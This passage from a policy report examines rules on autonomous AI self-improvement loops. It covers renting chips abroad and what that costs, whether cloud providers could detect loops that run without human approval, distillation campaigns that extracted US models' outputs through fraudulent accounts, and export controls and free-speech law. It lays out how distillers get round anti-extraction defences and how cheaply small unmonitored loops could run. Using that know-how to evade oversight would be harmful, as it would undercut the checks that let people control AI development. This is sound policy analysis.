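These measures are all meant to keep foreign companies away from American chips. With a self-improvement rule, the problem would instead be that an American bound by the rule may go abroad for chips. The table shows how each measure would apply to two such customers, the Berkeley student and the San Francisco laboratory, if they rented computers in Malaysia.

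| Measure | Customers it covers | Student | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Companies from China and other embargoed countries | No | No, and new chips for its own use need no licence |
| Remote Access Security Act (not law) | Foreign customers | No | No |
| 2024 proposal (never finished) | Foreign customers of US clouds and their resellers | No | No |
| January 2026 licence conditions | Remote users from eight listed places | No | No |

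The November rule even makes Malaysia a little more attractive to the laboratory, since the laboratory's foreign competitors there now need licences for new chips. The rule's one benefit to a regulator is that sellers must report shipments that use the American exemption. Those reports would help a regulator count the chips that a San Francisco company keeps abroad, which is information that a cap on the whole group's computing, as in the Dublin example, would require.

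Congress could bind both customers directly, because a law on self-improving AI can apply to Americans abroad. It would then need a way to learn about the rental. BIS could require a licence, modelled on the November rule, for chips that go to any data centre that provides computing for autonomous successor training, whatever the customer's nationality. The chips already remain under US jurisdiction abroad, and the rule already treats some changes in their use as a transfer.

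The knowledge test would be difficult to apply. A data centre can check company records to find out that Alibaba owns Apex, but no similar record shows whether a training loop involves a person. The licence would therefore mostly apply to customers who admitted what they were doing.

### What it costs to rent a loop

The cost of renting follows from a short formula. If a training run uses *C* operations and each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, then

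chip-hours = *C* / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600)

At $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs $139 million. A run of 10^22 costs about $14,000.

Specialist cloud companies charged roughly $2 to $3 an hour for an H100 in 2025, so $2 is at the low end. Renting a B300, a newer chip, cost $7.19 an hour on November 24, 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). A B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at the same precision, so the work an H100 does in an hour cost about $3.10 on a B300, which is also more than $2.

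| Size of run | H100-hours | Chips needed for 90 days | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 6,900 | 3 | $14,000 | $22,000 |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | 320 | $1.4 million | $2.2 million |
| 10^26 | 69 million | 32,000 | $139 million | $215 million |

A provider could not overlook the largest run, because it would have to negotiate a contract, check that the customer could pay, and probably order machines and electricity just for that run. Asking the customer a few more questions would add almost nothing to the cost.

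A customer renting chips for the middle run would also go through a sales department, and an identity check would reveal the customer's real name. But the run uses fewer than half as many chips as the November threshold, so a Chinese customer could rent them without triggering a licence requirement.

The smallest run, which needs three chips for three months or 64 chips for four and a half days, looks like an ordinary order from a university course or a hospital building an image classifier. A provider with 10,000 H100s could serve about 3,000 customers renting three chips each, and many customers pay by card and never speak to anyone. An identity check could record who they were, but the provider couldn't tell from the size of an order which customer to look at. The student's full month on 64 chips would cost $92,000 or more, which might prompt a salesperson to call.

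These prices exclude the experiments leading up to a final run, which can cost far more than the run itself. But a loop that starts from K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash avoids the cost of the original training.

### Whether a provider could recognise the loop

A provider can often tell training from ordinary use without reading any files. During training, thousands of chips work in sync and draw power in a regular rhythm, with pauses when they save their progress. Chips that answer users' questions are busier when people are awake. A self-improvement loop would mix the two patterns, because the model first generates attempts at problems and then trains on them, but any reinforcement learning does the same, and nearly every developer now uses it.

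The lack of a person in the loop is much harder for a provider to observe. Even if a new training run always starts within seconds of the last test, including at four in the morning, a person may have planned the runs. Researchers often queue hundreds before going home, and scheduling software starts each one when the last has finished. A provider could also miss a person who approves each new model, because an engineer in Berkeley who does so by messaging a colleague leaves no trace in a Malaysian data centre.

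Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 customers run closed loops. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag 9 customers who run closed loops and about 200 who don't. An investigator would have to check about 23 flagged customers, on average, to find one closed loop.

To inspect a customer's work, a cloud provider would have to read code, logs and perhaps the model itself. Rented machines hold trade secrets, patients' records and unpublished research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips while building their own AI, so a duty to inspect would let them study their competitors' methods. Customers outside the United States would also suspect that the US government was reading their data, and some could not agree to an inspection without breaking their own countries' privacy laws.

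A less intrusive rule could require the customer to declare whether a large run is autonomous and to keep the logs for a fixed period. A false declaration would be an offence. The provider would record only the chips and hours, and an official with a warrant could ask for more. The rule would probably be worth the trouble above a few hundred chips. It would work reasonably well for companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but would do little to stop someone who had already decided to break the law for $14,000.

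### Where the customers would go

During the comment period for the 2024 rule, cloud industry groups warned that identity checks would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. That risk depends on who makes the chips. A rule for American cloud companies covers Amazon's data centre in Singapore but not a nearby Malaysian competitor. The November rule applies to both if they use the advanced chips it covers, and a foreign company cannot avoid it by building those chips into a larger machine.

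Large providers have reacted quickly. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) links DayOne's decision to cut ties directly to the US blacklisting. Nvidia told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Large providers need Nvidia's next chips and bank financing, so the US government can influence them without sending officials to Johor.

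Chinese developers can still rent computers in China, use Huawei's chips, or try small providers that ask few questions. These are poor substitutes for Moonshot, because a frontier model needs a very large number of fast chips in one place. Almost any of these options would be enough for a loop that runs on three chips. A small customer could also use online marketplaces where people rent out spare machines, and a provider with a few dozen chips may have no compliance staff.

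The rule has left some Asian data centres short of customers. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and November 24. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, Stan (2026) quotes the head of Liquid Compute, which tracks these prices, saying that data centres with spare capacity are "trying to broker it into the US". Americans may now find it easier to rent chips in Asia, and the rule does not require anyone to ask what they plan to train.

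## Distillation from US models into open weights

A developer that cannot get enough chips, at home or abroad, can save computing power through distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model that someone else built. US officials accuse several Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Some of these companies publish the student models' weights, so people anywhere can build on abilities that came from a closed American model.

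### From a closed model to a free download

One such chain may run from OpenAI to Moonshot in Beijing and then to Cursor in San Francisco. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September 8 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train its Kimi K2 model. Moonshot published K2's weights in July 2025 and later developed them into K2.5. Cursor, an American company, then built a coding model, Composer 2, on K2.5. The link from GPT-4o to K2 is an allegation, but the later links are public. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that other prominent US developers build products on Chinese open models.

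| Link | What passes | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| US model to foreign developer | Answers, tool calls and any reasoning the provider shows | Weights and training methods |
| Developer to student model | Skills that the examples demonstrate, and some general reasoning | Much of the teacher's knowledge, and its safeguards |
| Student to the public | The student's full weights | Usually the training data, and with it any record of the teacher |
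| Public to the next model | Everything the student can do | The contract with the US provider |

When DeepSeek merges its own models, it can compare the student with each teacher's probabilities for every possible token. A rival normally sees only the tokens that the teacher wrote. It therefore trains the student to find those tokens more likely, by minimising

*L*(θ) = −Σₜ ln π_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

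Here *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the teacher's text, and π_θ is the probability the student assigns to that token given the question and the tokens before it. A token adds 0.69 to the total when the student assigns it a probability of 50%, but only 0.11 once that probability rises to 90%.

The student model learns something from each token, so a page of reasoning usually teaches it more than a final answer. It learns tool use in the same way, since a transcript of an agent running a test, reading the error and fixing the code shows what to do at every step. It learns to refuse requests only if the examples include refusals, and a developer looking for skills has little reason to keep those.

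### What a student gains in experiments

*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on reasoning from three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and answers without the reasoning raised it only to 3.4%. On MATH, a harder set, training with the reasoning scored just one to five points higher than training without it.

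The GSM8K result is less impressive than it looks. Meta's chat version of the same small model scores about 78%, so the near-zero starting score probably came from a base model that had not learned to set out an answer.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. When trained on summaries of the reasoning, the student solved 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 percentage points, but it still solved most of the problems. Neither figure shows how well the student would have done without any data from Claude.

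In the s1 project, published in 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics contest before this training and 15 after it. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. Alibaba had already paid for the more expensive training that gave the model most of the mathematics, so the s1 training mainly had to teach it to use that mathematics in long arguments.

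### What Anthropic and the US government allege

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP, it accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood.

Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June, according to Euronext (2026), it told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. In September, Anthropic reported far higher totals in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

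| Company | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September disclosure | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
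| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training, but others may only have served customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

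Rival developers also used Claude for research work, according to the same disclosure. Zhipu had it write tasks with solutions and tests, grade other models' outputs and filter training data. Alibaba used it to develop practice environments and study new model designs, while SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. If the account is accurate, these foreign companies went beyond copying an American model's answers and used it to help build their own new models, much as DeepSeek uses its own models in its pipeline.

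The White House joined the accusations in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. TechRadar reports that the State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). They called distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

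### The replies, and what outsiders can check

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where US Commerce Department officials raised the issue. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

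The evidence that is easiest to check comes from Chinese researchers. The journalists reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. These papers establish that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, but not that they committed fraud or how much the practice contributed to any company's best model.

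Anthropic's counts are specific but are based on private logs. Anthropic linked the accounts to companies through network and request records, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and campaigns for export controls, so it benefits if people believe the accusations. This is a good reason for an independent audit of the logs, but not for assuming that the counts are false.

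The government's advisory is harder to assess because its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills the companies allegedly copied but include no records that an outsider could test. The NSA, CISA and FBI date DeepSeek's copying for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet they list GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, among the source models. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind, but the dates as printed cannot all be right. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which is odd because OpenAI released that model with open weights.

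The accusation about Kimi K3 is the most disputed. Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 and had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation. Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But Anthropic had released Fable 5 by June 10, according to Shen's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (2026), at least five weeks before K3. That is very little time to design and pre-train a model of K3's size, but it could be enough to add Fable's answers during post-training.

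*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations. The agencies repeated the claim in September and called the amount of Fable data "significant", but it is unclear how much that is. According to Anthropic's disclosure that month, Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. The claim that Moonshot used Claude is therefore better supported than the claim that Fable shaped K3.

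### Main reason or one factor

Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne.

Measuring the effect of the American data directly would require training the same model twice, once with the data and once without. Only the Chinese companies could do that for their own models. The number of exchanges is a poor substitute because a small dataset can have a large effect. The s1 team nearly doubled a contest score with 1,000 examples, so the 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges in the February disclosure could have made a difference, even though they are a small amount of data compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3.

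DeepSeek's technical reports credit recent gains to training tasks that its own agents built, which supports the view that distillation is only one factor. This evidence is not conclusive, since the agents may have learned some of their skill from American models. The steady lag of Chinese models doesn't settle the question either, because a company could trail the leaders by a few months whether it copied them or did its own research with fewer chips.

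The two views may also concern different questions. Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge, which no one can distil cheaply from a few hundred million exchanges. A lead of four to seven months is small by comparison. Distillation could therefore account for a modest part of what K3 can do and still explain most of the recent catching up, particularly in programming and agent work, where the alleged campaigns were concentrated.

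Distillation also weakens chip controls, because the copying needs little compute. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens. Training a model like V4.1-Flash on all of them would take about 2.9 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the compute for its initial training, and 128 H100s could finish in a week. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since extraction at scale also requires advanced chips. That argument applies better to training the base model and to later reinforcement learning than to the copying.

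### What the remedies can stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. These terms bind customers who accept them, but not someone who buys transcripts from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, or who downloads a model trained on the outputs. Copyright offers little help, because US courts require a human author and a model's answer may not have one. A US provider could still sue for breach of contract or fraud, but would struggle to collect damages from a company in Hangzhou.

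Technical limits take effect sooner. In October, Anthropic described new defences that restrict access to Claude's full reasoning, detect and block attempts to extract it, and make repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that these defences cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the company's measure as the number of *reasoning* tokens extracted. A distiller might still collect answers, tool calls and summaries, and Anthropic's student model scored 71.8% with summaries.

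Efforts to block distillation also harm honest customers. 许 reports that the detector wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand, but that could still mean up to 1,000 in every million. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, and some developers have had to change their software. It has also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. In June, it had to withdraw part of its plan for enforcing limits on Fable 5 after AI researchers objected. The advisory suggests that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, but a customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it.

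One company's defences also shift copying to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's model, which it considered less well protected. Common standards among US providers would reduce this problem but would not protect abilities already in open-weight models, because anyone who runs K3 can distil from it without an account and see its full output probabilities.

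Government penalties would work more indirectly. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Putting a company on the Entity List would punish it for copying but would not block its queries. Treasury sanctions would hurt Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York and customers abroad, more than a start-up with neither.

Members of both parties in Congress support action against the copying of American models. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai predicts that future sanctions will target models and algorithms more directly, and argues that the dispute lets Washington extend its domestic policy agenda into its diplomacy.

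### How abilities get past a limit on US laboratories

A cap on self-improvement at American laboratories would still let them sell the models they were allowed to build. Even if a laboratory obeyed the cap, a Chinese company could distil one of its models and publish the weights of the resulting model, and the team in Jakarta could then start its own loop from a better model.

The same channel would spread a slowdown as well, and here the dispute over distillation's importance matters a great deal. Suppose US and Chinese laboratories progress at the same pace, with the Chinese *L* months behind. A rule cuts the American pace to a fraction *p* of what it was. If a share *d* of Chinese progress depends on copying and slows equally, the Chinese laboratories catch up after

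*T* = *L* / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)) months.

With a seven-month lag and a rule that halves the American pace, Chinese laboratories catch up in about a year and a half if *d* is 20%, and in almost four years if it is 70%. The real relationship would be messier, since copying yields less as the gap closes. But a US official who believes that distillation is the main reason for China's progress should expect a limit on American laboratories to slow China substantially, and the American lead to last longer than it would if distillation were a minor factor.

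Models that a laboratory keeps to itself are much safer from distillation because outsiders cannot query them. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it did not offer to the general public. Outsiders can still distill some of an internal model's ability if the laboratory uses that model to train one it sells.

Senator Becker's bill in California would make a laboratory wait before using a new model internally to train others. If the wait were 90 days and the laboratory sold the model from the first day, a foreign company could use it to write training tasks and grade answers three months before the laboratory itself could. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release in early 2026. California could remove the foreign company's head start by delaying public release for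 the same period, but ordinary customers would then have to wait too.

A rule could also require American providers to refuse work on autonomous successor training. They could notice such work more easily than a data centre in Malaysia could, because they can read the requests. A customer who asks for thousands of programming tasks with tests, then has the model grade thousands of attempts, is probably training a model. The provider still could not see whether a person approves each new version. If refused, the Berkeley student could send the same requests to K3.

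## Export controls on chips and model weights

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US export-control bureau BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export model weights, as the US already did for advanced chips, but it covered only closed models, and BIS never enforced it. It is still the best test of whether an export control could apply to a model trained abroad. Controls on chips have lasted longer and have probably done more.

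### Which weights needed a licence

The rule added a category for model weights, numbered 4E091, to the US list of controlled exports. A model's weights belonged in it only if they met three conditions:

- The developer had trained the model with at least 10^26 operations.
- Nobody had published the weights.
- The training had used at least as many operations as it would take to build a model as capable as the best published one.

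The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the control in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) by citing the risk that advanced models would help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or run mass surveillance.

Sending such weights to another country required a licence. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries, including Japan, Britain and Germany, were mostly exempt if they stored the weights securely. BIS would normally refuse a licence for a company based anywhere else, even in a friendly country such as India or Poland. Approved data centres also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If a full copy could leak out within six months, they had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully checked interface. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the threshold for this restriction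 would be only 90 kilobytes per second.

The third condition made the threshold rise as published models improved. If the best published model were as good as one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, an American laboratory could send a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations anywhere without this licence. This was sensible, because there is little point in restricting a model that people can match with a free download. But it also meant that a company in Beijing could loosen an American control by publishing a better model.

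The Bureau of Industry and Security also stated in its guidelines for approved data centres that they should not prevent the intentional publication of weights, data or code. An American company could therefore have published its best model worldwide, including in China, but would have needed a licence to sell one copy to a bank in Warsaw. The compute threshold has also become outdated. According to Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, so the control would not have applied to them.

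### A rule that stayed on the books

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Nvidia, which had opposed the rule, welcomed the decision, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). But the text stayed in the regulations. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that exporters might face penalties later.

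BIS ended this odd situation in November 2026, when it formally withdrew the rule and issued the remote-access rule. The new rule does not replace the control on weights, so an American laboratory would no longer need a 4E091 licence to sell a copy of its weights to a company in Malaysia.

### Claiming a model through its chips

An export control applies to things that leave a country. When Moonshot uploads K3 in Beijing and someone in Jakarta downloads it, nothing leaves the United States. An American export control could apply only if the United States claimed that the weights were in some sense an American product.

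The foreign direct product rule makes claims of this kind. Since 1959, the United States has asserted authority over certain goods that foreigners make directly from controlled American technology. In 2020 it used the rule to stop a Taiwanese factory from making advanced chips for Huawei. The Diffusion Rule extended the idea to AI models by treating a data centre as a factory that produces weights:

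1. A factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip with American tools or software, so US export rules cover the chip wherever it goes.
2. A company in Thailand fills a data centre with these chips.
3. If someone uses the data centre to train a model in category 4E091, US rules cover the weights too, wherever they go.
4. Compressing the weights or training them further does not release them.

The White House suspects that Moonshot trained K3 on restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. If it did, and if the training took more than 10^26 operations and BIS was enforcing the rule, Moonshot would have needed an American licence to copy the unpublished weights from Thailand to Beijing. BIS would probably have refused. But the category does not cover published weights, so Moonshot could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing K3 straight from the Thai data centre. The rule would therefore have encouraged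 a foreign developer to release its model to everyone instead of keeping it private.

Congress could remove the exemption for published weights, but then someone would have to prove where a model came from. A file of weights doesn't show which chips were used to train it, and a developer can use several kinds. American officials might claim jurisdiction even over models trained on Chinese chips. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US rules, because Huawei probably made them with American technology. By that reasoning, US export law would cover nearly every large model in the world, including those of Mistral in France, which trains on Nvidia chips.

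Such a claim would do little to Moonshot beyond what the Entity List can already do. Like an import ban, it would mainly affect American cloud companies and hosting sites, which could break the law by passing the files on.

### Four years of chip rules

Controls on chips have a firmer basis than controls on model weights because the best chips depend on American designs and a few suppliers. Sutter (2025), in *U.S. Export Controls and China*, says the wider effort to restrict China's access to advanced semiconductors began in 2018. The controls aimed at AI began in October 2022, and Nvidia or the US government has repeatedly weakened them.

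| Date | Change in US rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that calculate fast and also exchange data fast | Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Limits based on processing performance, including for Chinese-owned companies abroad | Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | The government allowed sales again that summer for 15% of the revenue |
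| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | The government takes 25%, but sales have stopped |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Owners of existing data centres have until February 2027 to apply |

As of December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still presumes that it will refuse licences to sell Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. BIS says it may approve sales of the older H200 if an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips and the buyer screens its own customers. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the government collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to a foreign customer. The Constitution does not allow the government to tax the export itself.

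Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reports that White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" Nvidia's H200 chip. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, though it still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

Some buyers use smugglers. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million in H100s and H200s to China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024,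 with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could do four training runs of 10^26 operations in three months. Smuggled chips are usually scattered among many buyers, so they are much less useful for one large run but still adequate for small self-improvement loops.

Confusion about the law may also have helped Chinese companies. In May 2026, the Commerce Department reminded sellers that they still need a licence to sell to Chinese-owned companies outside China. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that the guidance suggests American firms had been selling to these companies illegally.

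### What the defence bill would add

By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed the bills for the first time. Congress had not yet passed the combined bill.

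The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict remote access. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chip-making machines, including those of ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own rules. Beijing has denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

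The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Companies might comply by allowing inspections, signing statements, or making the chips respond to signals. A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The chip would sign its response with a secret key so that another machine could not reply in its place.

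The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called these requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but it has since announced that some cloud customers abroad must install software that can track its chips. Tracking would help catch smugglers by showing that a chip was in Johor, for example, but it would not show what the chip's user was training.

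### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without the controls, so the best evidence comes from the developers' own accounts. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's narrower world knowledge partly to less training compute than leading closed models had. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Qwen, said in January 2026 that serving customers took most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Such a shortage matters for self-improvement, which needs spare chips for experiments. Moonshot's estimate that losing overseas computing would double the time between its releases also suggests that limited computing slows development.

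DeepSeek-V3, the usual counterexample, shows a weakness in the first version of the controls more than it shows that a real shortage does no harm, because it was trained on H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. It competed with American models after about two months of training on 2,048 of them, and DeepSeek reworked the training so that the chips' slow connections mattered less. V4.1-Flash is better evidence for efficiency, since it nearly matches frontier models on most benchmarks with only slightly more initial training than V3.

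Chinese chips are a partial substitute. In May 2025, Huawei described training a model with 718 billion parameters on 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. But that August, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Ascend chips and had returned to Nvidia's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output that year would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's. The MATCH Act is meant to stop China from closing that gap.

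A simple formula gives a sense of how much delay a shortage can cause. If a developer has 1/*R* of the leaders' compute, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the developer can match today's leaders after

*T* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

Barnett cites estimates of *g* between 3 and 60. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be 25 months behind at the low rate and seven months behind at the high rate. Halving its compute again would add about eight months at the low rate or two months at the high rate. The developer would stay that much further behind, but the delay would grow only if the difference in compute kept growing.

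The formula assumes that everyone learns the more efficient methods at once and that nobody copies a rival's model. In practice, Chinese developers have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023, near the short end of the range. Distillation, rented chips and their own engineering could all have kept the lag short. The controls have probably slowed them by months rather than years, but this is an inference.

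### Whether free speech protects weights

A US law against publishing or downloading weights would end up in court. The closest precedents are challenges to 1990s rules that classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeal panel sided with Bernstein in 1999 by two votes to one, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it allowed the government to take into account what the code does.

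Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. They favour government approval before companies release dangerous models, and argue that the Constitution would allow it:

1. The First Amendment protects code when people use it to communicate ideas to one another.
2. Researchers write, read and discuss training algorithms, so it probably protects them.
3. Weights are instructions to a machine that nobody discusses number by number, so it probably does not protect them.
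4. Even if it does, the government may require a licence before release if the standards are clear, decisions are quick, courts can review them, and the government has to justify each refusal.

The first premise is plausible but unsettled, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. The third is the most disputed. The 1999 ruling left open whether object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is protected, because Bernstein's case did not involve it. Mark and Scher nevertheless read the ruling as denying object code protection, and they compare weights to object code. But the First Amendment protects a digital film even though nobody reads the numbers in its file. One reply is that a film file reproduces something its maker chose to express, whereas weights produce text that nobody has written yet. Mark and Scher also consider the objection that a language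 model's function is to produce expression, so a court could not separate function from expression.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating in Beijing, has no First Amendment rights there, but a Berkeley student could claim a right to receive its K3 model.

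The fourth premise depends on what triggers the licence. Courts review rules more strictly when they target the content of speech. A test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon looks like such a rule, though Mark and Scher think it could survive, because the Supreme Court has accepted limits on speech to prevent future terrorism. A licence triggered by autonomous training would be easier to defend, since it doesn't depend on the content of the model's output. Congress would have to create the licence explicitly, because courts no longer let agencies infer such large powers from vague laws.

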